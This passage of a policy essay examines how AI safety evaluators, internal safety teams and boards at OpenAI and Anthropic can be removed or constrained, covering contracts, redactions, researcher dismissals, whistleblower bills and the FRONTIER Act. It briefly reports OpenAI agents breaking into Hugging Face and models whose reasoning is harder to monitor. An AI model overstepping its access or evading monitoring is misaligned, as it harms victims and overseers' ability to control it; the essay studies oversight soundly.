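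The excerpts partly show what a dismissed evaluator could publish. A tester may use its work for research and academic publication only if it submits the text to OpenAI and gets written approval first. Nothing in the excerpts lifts this requirement when the contract ends, so an evaluator who lost the job would still need OpenAI's consent. Under a separate excerpt, the duty of confidence ends two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets. Several generations of models come out in two years, and a warning about a model that is no longer used has little practical value.

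The 2026 pilots are more open in at least one respect. Transluce has published its main conditions, and Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Publishing the termination clause would be a small further step. If OpenAI's lawyers consider the clause too sensitive to publish, an evaluator could at least say who can invoke it and how much notice they must give.

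### Removal without dismissal

A removal protection would do little in a six-week pilot. Thirty days' notice, which is common in commercial contracts, would take up about 70 percent of Transluce's time on site, and a hearing on whether OpenAI had good cause would probably finish after the pilot did. The decision that matters for Transluce is whether it gets a second contract. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that relies on broader access, but they have not finalised the details, so Transluce will write its first report before OpenAI has decided how much access to offer next.

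OpenAI has given access in even smaller increments. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If OpenAI had disliked the early results, it could have chosen not to invite them back. The article is openly critical, and Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the account of the visits is specific.

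Approval of staff gives the company a say in who does the reviewing. OpenAI has an understandable reason to want this. AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside them could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The screening grounds that Transluce lists are also sensible. But Transluce does not say that OpenAI must give reasons for a refusal or that anyone reviews it. A company could reject a researcher who had embarrassed it, using confidentiality as a pretext, without ending the evaluator's contract. Removal protections would not prevent this because they don't apply at the hiring stage.

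Evaluators can also lose some access to people and documents during the work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility or security risks, or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information might be unfavourable. This commitment resembles the EU rule that a company may not dismiss an auditor over a difference of opinion, and it has a similar weakness. Most internal documents at an AI company contain some intellectual property, so OpenAI will usually have a pretext for withholding them.

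OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone who is not on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

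Suppose an engineer on the list tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring tool for two days during a training run. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this, and OpenAI declines. Apollo then asks for the logs, which OpenAI withholds as a security risk. Apollo still has its desks, laptops and contract, but it cannot publish the finding. It can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

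Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are fair points about a first pilot, but they also mean that OpenAI can grant or withhold deeper access after it has seen the first reports.

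Evaluators had described these weaknesses before the pilots began. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight in decisions. In October, METR published its own proposals, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments, it wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its alignment assessment with METR would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

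### A right to speak in place of tenure

Tenure makes it hard for a company to remove a reviewer. A company can still remove a reviewer who has a right to speak publicly, but the reviewer can tell people about it. The right to speak may be more useful to an evaluator on a short contract, who can use it the same day without going to court or waiting for anyone to define "neglect".

It is also less likely to entrench poor judgement, since the company can still drop an evaluator who keeps misreading its logs. Evaluators do make mistakes. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. If an evaluator has the right to answer, the company can say the work was bad, the evaluator can disagree, and outsiders can compare the two accounts.

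That comparison only works if both sides can show their evidence. Most of METR's evidence comes from inside the companies it reviews, and its rights to publish and to discuss redactions have varied a good deal between jobs. CNA describes the terms of the three-week test that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran at OpenAI in the summer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out the terms of a lighter review based only on Anthropic's internal report. METR's larger study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic had different terms again.

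| METR's work in 2026 | Company's power over the text | METR's right to discuss redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring system, July to August | OpenAI could redact sensitive information; METR agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report | METR could not independently disclose redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, published 20 October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | METR stated that Anthropic made no redactions |
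| Study of research acceleration at Anthropic, published 5 November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing parts |
| Embedded work at Anthropic, announced 15 October | No veto; narrowly defined redactions | METR can publicly question redactions |

METR's study, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far of what a right to speak can do. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was a large part of the reason. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.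 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These findings were inconvenient for Anthropic, because they came out while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks to faster progress. METR used its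 right to disclose by adding a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, then defended the redactions in a public statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because a faster race would worsen the risk that METR was assessing. McCandlish might never have had to give either reason if METR had not had the right to mention the redactions.

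McCandlish also said that the study was separate from the embedded evaluations, so it does not test the narrower redaction rules that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic also did not try to remove METR. If it had done so on the grounds that METR's estimate was wrong, METR would have needed the redacted evidence to defend itself. A right to speak is much weaker in a dispute about error than in a dispute about access. An evaluator can say that it was denied access without revealing anything confidential, but it usually needs the data to show that its analysis was sound.

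METR's earlier experience with Anthropic is mildly reassuring. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its widest access yet, so METR evidently kept its position despite the critical review. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and disputed only the evidence for it. We can therefore infer little from this case about what would happen to an evaluator who told a company not to launch a model.

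Common standards could make evaluators' agreements easier to compare. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could see who had a veto, who approved the staff and who controlled access without piecing this together from blog posts and news stories. A standard report should also include the termination terms, because an evaluator's freedom to publish is worth less if the company can end the work the day before a draft is due. But a standard report would not give the evaluator any right that the agreement leaves out.

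The usefulness of evaluators' right to speak depends partly on when they can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. In a pilot as short as Transluce's, however, the evaluators may have left OpenAI by the time they can publish, and OpenAI may already have chosen their successors.

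### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is the clearest case of a company paying its own reviewer. Accenture will try to break new models' safeguards, assess their alignment and test their protections. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

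Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the commercial relationship runs in both directions, and a dispute over an evaluation could affect much larger business between them. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and treat financial and operational dependence as a threat to independence. A directly funded, five-year programme is hard to reconcile with those criteria. The programme could still give Accenture more security than Transluce has with its six weeks, but only if Anthropic cannot end it early, and coverage of the deal does not mention a termination clause.

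OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This promise covers the fee for work an evaluator has already agreed to do, so an evaluator who reports bad news gets paid but has no assurance of another contract.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment beyond access and free model use, KSL reports. Transluce also accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices, infrastructure and workspace. An evaluator that takes no fee can more easily stop working with a company, or keep operating if the company ends the work. Pooled funding would give evaluators without generous donors the same advantage, but they would still depend on the company for access.

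## How are reviewers inside or created by a company protected?

An outside evaluator that loses its contract with one AI company can still work for another, but a company's own safety staff could lose their jobs, and management can usually fire them without giving a reason. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposed giving safety teams some of the protection against removal that the leaders of American independent agencies have had.

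Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, used the Federal Reserve as an example. Its governors' long terms are staggered, so a president cannot quickly replace them all, and its money comes from interest on government securities and not from Congress. Without that distance, Caputo argues, a president might run the economy hot before every election. Courts have since weakened the legal position of most such agencies, but a company can still copy the design. Caputo suggested three changes:

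- The board would ratify appointments to the safety team's senior group, instead of only being consulted by the chief executive.
- Members of the team and the group would have removal protections.
- A fund that does not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work, so that standing up to the chief executive would not threaten their livelihoods.

Caputo accepted that protecting a company's safety team would slow the company down and use up resources. Critics similarly complain that independent agencies get in the way of an elected president. But the president and the agencies are both supposed to serve the public, whereas an AI company's profits can conflict with public safety. Caputo therefore thought this protection served the public good, though he also wanted outside regulation.

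The proposal doesn't specify the grounds for removal, so it's unclear whether a safety team that keeps making the same mistake could lose its position. Caputo also doesn't say who would decide whether those grounds had been met. The board is the obvious choice because it would ratify the appointments, but then the team's security would depend on the board's.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Caputo's main example was OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as it stood in 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to the group, which decided whether to take a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive chose the group's members and chair after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the rules included no protection against removal. If the Preparedness Team saw a risk, the group could disagree and recommend doing nothing.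 The board was supposed to be a check on the chief executive, but it relied on information from people the chief executive had chosen.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group consists of leaders from across the company who oversee the framework and recommend safeguards. The company's top leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

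In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It gives the group an advisory role, including the ability to propose changes to the document. It doesn't explain how members join or leave the group, and it leaves the details of deployment governance to the older framework.

The group's strongest powers are also in the older framework. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), an analysis by two advocacy groups that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the 2025 framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The 2026 framework, which California can enforce with penalties, does not give the group that responsibility. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says only that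 safety determinations may go to the group for review. The older framework may also be replaced, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

The group's members are OpenAI leaders, so they also have ordinary jobs at the company. A rule that protected only their seats in the group would do little for them if management could still remove them from those jobs.

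Management can also remove safety staff from their roles without dismissing them. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from head of preparedness to a role focused on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksander Madry*. OpenAI said he would still do core safety work. Two months earlier, it had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under control, less than a year after creating it.

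In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the Preparedness Team's work among existing teams. A spokesperson told The Next Web that OpenAI had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for each type of risk all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Even on the company's account, management decides how to organise the team, so Caputo's protections would have to cover reassignment and reorganisation as well as dismissal, which is a lot to ask of a company that often reorganises for ordinary reasons.

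### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the advisory group, has much more formal power. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the company's chief scientist and head of security (Carrier Management, 2024), so some members were reviewing work they were responsible for. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and the other members were three directors from outside the company. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release.

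In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain goes through one by one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require the company to reduce risks and can halt the release of a model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe that board's meetings.

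The agreements protect the committee's powers better than they protect its members. Under the agreements, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. But none of the concessions in the analysis limits how the nonprofit's board may change its own committee, so by default the board chooses the committee's members and can replace them without giving a reason.

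In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors who could vote Kolter out of the committee's chair therefore also oversaw the company's business. In such a vote, they would owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission and the public, but some of them might still be influenced by business concerns if the committee had halted a launch that the company had spent months preparing.

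A new chair would also have to stay off the company's board, which keeps the office at some distance from the business but doesn't protect Kolter personally. The agreements required a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, and a month before the deadline OpenAI had not named one. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission, but not before it replaces the committee's members. Requiring notice for that too would take little effort and would give the attorneys general three weeks to ask why. California's attorney general has shown he is willing to confront OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack.

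The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back, and he still chaired the committee in September. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI has not published the dates or reasons, so it is hard to know how much the delays hurt the company.

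The committee's members are part-time directors, and the advocacy groups found no public sign that anyone works for the committee full time. The members depend on the company's staff to tell them what is going on. Management could therefore weaken the committee indirectly by removing the staff who brief it.

### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had very strong formal protection. It governed a nonprofit, so no shareholders could vote the directors out, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

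Nobody dismissed those directors, so a for-cause clause would not have helped them. They had the legal power to remove Altman but needed the staff to stay, because an AI company is worth very little without its researchers. Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who argues that a safety team will not survive unless the company's basic structure includes a power strong enough to counterbalance the chief executive. OpenAI's structure did include one, which is why Caputo concedes that good institutions might not be enough. By October 2024, he writes, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left.

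The board may also have made a mistake. It explained itself poorly, and many employees did not trust its decision. But the same threat to leave would have worked even if the board had been right. Staff and investors can force out a protected reviewer with poor judgement, but only when they dislike the reviewer's decision.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint directors to its board. By July 2026 those directors formed a majority, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). The trust doesn't test models itself, so it is a reviewer only in the sense that it chooses people who oversee the company.

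Trustees serve one-year terms, which would usually leave a reviewer exposed to non-renewal. But when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would elect their successors, so management cannot remove a trustee by declining to renew their term. However, a group that chooses its own members may keep choosing people who share its mistakes.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The shareholders would not need to accuse any trustee of wrongdoing. Yoshino and Lemos describe these override powers as "little-understood". Anthropic has not published the trust's governing agreement, so outsiders can't check how large the majority must be or whether anyone can remove a single trustee mid-term. These rules will matter more if Anthropic sells shares to the public, because new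 investors will then hold some of the votes.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They worked closely with independent reviewers but were not independent themselves in the way a board committee is. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's response to the attack.

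The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI opened an investigation. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

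| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR and a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, and he had permission to discuss his safety proposal with Greenblatt |
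| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to end her access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Balesni calls the stated reason for the dismissals a pretext and worries that OpenAI will use them as an excuse to cut off METR. In his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak shares that worry and says he believes the company dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

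OpenAI denies all of this. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told the Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, that using it was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself a problem. It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

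The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. It counts against OpenAI that the researchers say they never received a written explanation, and that its remark about the inbox leaves Wang's offence unclear. In OpenAI's favour, there had been a real leak, and the company had tolerated a lot of public criticism from its staff. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recalls that Korbak had once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy to be allowed to say so. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI also dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, again without making clear what they were accused of leaking.

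No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the 2026 dismissals. OpenAI signed up METR as one of four evaluators in November, so the fear that it would drop METR has not come true so far. But we can't infer from this why the three people were dismissed. OpenAI may have wanted to work with METR only through channels it controlled, or it may have changed its plans after the public reaction.

A contract that allowed dismissal only for misconduct would probably not have saved them, because serious mishandling of secrets is misconduct and OpenAI says theirs was serious. The dismissal procedure and who made the decision would have mattered more. The Supreme Court required an explanation of the evidence in Lisa Cook's case, whereas Korbak says he got no details and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. If OpenAI reasonably objected that it can't discuss a leak without revealing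 more secrets, an arbitrator bound to confidentiality could examine the evidence in private.

The company also promised to be "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", according to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. If Wang's account is accurate, opening the email was a good-faith mistake. But the promise doesn't entitle employees to have someone else decide whether a mistake was made in good faith, and OpenAI made that judgement itself about people who had criticised its safety decisions.

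### How whistleblower law differs from tenure

Tenure limits the reasons for which an employer can dismiss someone. Whistleblower law forbids an employer to punish someone for a protected disclosure, but leaves the employer free to dismiss them for any other lawful reason, or for none. The law does not protect employees who have made no such disclosure.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal whistleblower protections for the AI industry. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains how a claim would work. The employee would first have to show that a disclosure contributed to the dismissal, and the burden of proof would then shift to the employer. An employee who won would get the job back, with double back pay, interest and compensation.

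The bill protects disclosures about breaches of federal law and about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says that highly speculative fears about the future would probably not qualify. The bill might therefore not protect someone in Balesni's position. He had argued that companies should not build models whose reasoning humans cannot read, and a company could call that a fear about models that do not exist yet.

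The bill covers reports to government officials and to people inside the company with the authority to act, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and those conversations might be covered. A conversation with METR or Greenblatt probably would not be, even if it was useful for safety.

The bill can protect an employee who reports a serious danger that turns out not to exist, because it requires only a reasonable belief. Whistleblower law is also less likely than tenure to keep someone with poor judgement in the job. If a tester reports a danger and also miscounts refusals in three reviews in a row, the company can try to prove that it would have dismissed the tester for the miscounting anyway. Under a rule that allowed dismissal only for misconduct, it might have to keep the tester. But a good tester who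 has disclosed nothing and is dismissed for annoying the head of product would have no claim under the bill.

The bill covers a company's employees and independent contractors, but not outside evaluators who work for another organisation, such as METR. Gitau and colleagues want to extend it to anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They also want to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately, because a company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. Finally, they propose a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a disclosure is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise.

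State law offers some protection in the meantime. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025, California's main whistleblower statute covered only reports of lawbreaking. California has since enacted SB 53, which they described as banning retaliation against people who disclose critical risks from frontier AI.

The bill would also stop companies from making employees sign away their rights. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to accept very broad non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI later said it had cancelled these terms for all current and former employees, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still let other companies propose such terms.

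### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a stronger removal protection than any the AI bodies above have made public. Meta, then called Facebook, designed the board in 2019 to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It put a trust between itself and the members. Meta appoints the trustees, who oversee the board's administration. Under the charter, they can remove a member early for breaking the code of conduct, but not for the member's decisions about content.

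So if members order Meta to restore a post that its executives object to, Meta cannot dismiss them, and the trustees cannot do so on Meta's behalf. A member who misreads the facts of a case, even repeatedly, keeps the seat as long as they follow the code. Members can serve up to three three-year terms, so the trust can correct a bad appointment by waiting for the term to end. As with other fixed terms, a member who wants another one may think about that when deciding a case.

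Meta could also put pressure on the board through funding. It committed $130 million to the trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take money back after a decision it dislikes, but it can decide not to give more. Yoshino and Lemos, who are members of the board, recommend that AI companies create similar bodies with irrevocable funding and with fixed, staggered terms that can end early only for cause. Staggering would prevent a company from replacing the whole body at once.

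Yoshino and Lemos report that Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether posts stay up and more than 300 nonbinding recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This record suggests that a company can tolerate reviewers it cannot dismiss for their decisions. It is weaker evidence that the removal rule made the members independent, because the funding, the trust and the publicity began at the same time as the rule. Yoshino and Lemos also describe no case in which Meta or the trustees tried to remove a member over a decision.

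The board's mistakes also do relatively little harm. A small panel hears each case and the whole board votes on the draft decision, so one member with poor judgement can rarely decide the result alone. A wrong decision leaves one post up or takes one down, and Meta can put a post back. An AI company that gave a similar body power over launches would be protecting people who make decisions worth billions of dollars, some of them about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The company also could not recall a model once people had downloaded it.

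## Can the law protect AI reviewers from removal?

Meta's Oversight Board is protected by a charter and a trust that Meta set up. Congress could impose similar protection on unwilling companies, for instance by forbidding AI companies to dismiss an outside reviewer over a finding, much as EU law does for financial auditors. The main federal bill on private AI reviewers contains no such rule. The Constitution is an obstacle to protecting government reviewers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president may remove at will officials who exercise executive power, even where Congress has provided otherwise.

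### How the FRONTIER Act would license reviewers

Six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September, after the House had referred the bill to two committees. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated the day before introduction, provides for two kinds of private reviewer:

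- Compliance auditors check each year whether a company has followed its own safety framework. They need no licence. A company must hire one if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- Independent verification organisations (IVOs) judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. They need a federal licence. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must hire one, in addition to a compliance auditor.

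A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. It would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure an acceptable level of protection against catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Protection is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe.

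The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, which is odd because their clients will all be large AI companies. It leaves the details to the Under Secretary, who must write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding within 180 days of enactment. The Comptroller General, the government's auditor, would also report every year on how independent the IVOs are.

### Could a company replace its IVO after a bad report?

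The company chooses its IVO from those licensed. It must "retain" one for ongoing assessment or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, but it does not have to keep the same one. The bill sets no minimum term for the contract and no grounds for ending it, and the company need not tell the Under Secretary why it has changed reviewers. A company that dislikes a report could sign with a second IVO and drop the first the next day, as long as its contract with the first allowed this.

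The company would find it harder to suppress the report. Suppose an IVO finds a company's safeguards against biological misuse inadequate and submits its report on 1 March. The Under Secretary receives it at the same time as the company. The company has until 15 March to tell the IVO how it will fix the problem, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. By 31 March the company must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary of its findings.

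If the company dismisses the IVO on 2 March, it is unclear who signs the opinion. The bill refers to "the IVO", which most naturally means the one that wrote the report, but the company could claim that its new IVO had taken over. A more obliging reviewer might then declare the fixes adequate before the end of the month. The Under Secretary could see from the two documents that the reviewers disagreed, but the bill provides no way to settle which document counts.

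A dismissal before the report would do more damage. IVOs decide how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. The duty to report applies to an IVO that the company has retained, so it seems to end with the contract. An IVO dismissed in month five might have alarming notes but no obligation or clear right to turn them into a report. It could still refer violations of the verification rules to the Attorney General. It would also have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it had already determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but most worrying findings fall well short of that.

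One useful tool against this kind of shopping around is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time, either to reproduce earlier findings or to check whether the company has fixed a problem. The bill lets the Under Secretary direct "a licensed IVO" to do this, not necessarily the company's current one, so the Under Secretary could arguably send the dismissed IVO back in. Companies that expected this would gain much less from dismissing an IVO, but the deterrent depends on an official who is willing to use the power.

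Congress could close the gap with a short clause. EU law requires both a company and its financial auditor to explain the auditor's early departure to the oversight authority, and the FRONTIER Act could require the same for IVOs. The Under Secretary might be able to do this without that clause, since the bill allows any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system. But a company would probably challenge a regulation that restricted its right to end a private contract, and a court might want clearer authority from Congress.

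Compliance auditors have somewhat different protections. The company may not make their pay depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The part of the bill on IVOs has no equivalent rule on pay and leaves such matters to regulation. But compliance auditors have no express right to send their report directly to the government. The company receives the report and then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company can also pay in full for a harsh audit and hire a different auditor the following year.

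### How an IVO could lose its licence

Losing its licence, unlike losing a client, would put an IVO out of business. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change has compromised its independence from the industry.
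4. Models that it verified do not have, or did not have, acceptable protection against catastrophic risk.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed to comply with its duties under the bill.

Most of the removal rules for judges and commissioners exclude or discourage removal for honest error. Under the bill, honest error can require revocation of an IVO's licence. An IVO that wrongly clears a dangerous model can keep its licence only if it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and the company's failure to make them was to blame. It cannot defend itself by showing that it took ordinary care. Obsolete methods are also a ground for revocation, even if the IVO is not at fault. The Under Secretary must also write rules on when corrective action or loss of the licence is mandatory, so a warning may be possible in minor cases. But once the Under Secretary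 has made one of the six findings, the bill requires revocation.

An IVO with poor judgement would therefore have trouble staying in business, at least if its mistakes were dangerous. One that raises too many false alarms is safer, because the ground on verified models applies when an IVO wrongly clears a model. An IVO can lose its licence over a false alarm only if it also broke its plan or one of its legal duties. Its clients will probably have the opposite preference, tolerating a reviewer that misses problems and resenting one that invents them. If both removal powers work as written, the state will remove lax reviewers and companies will remove strict ones, including those whose warnings are correct.

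The bill does protect an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed while licensed, unless someone can prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An honest mistake can still end an IVO's business, but it won't also make the IVO liable for billions of dollars in damage.

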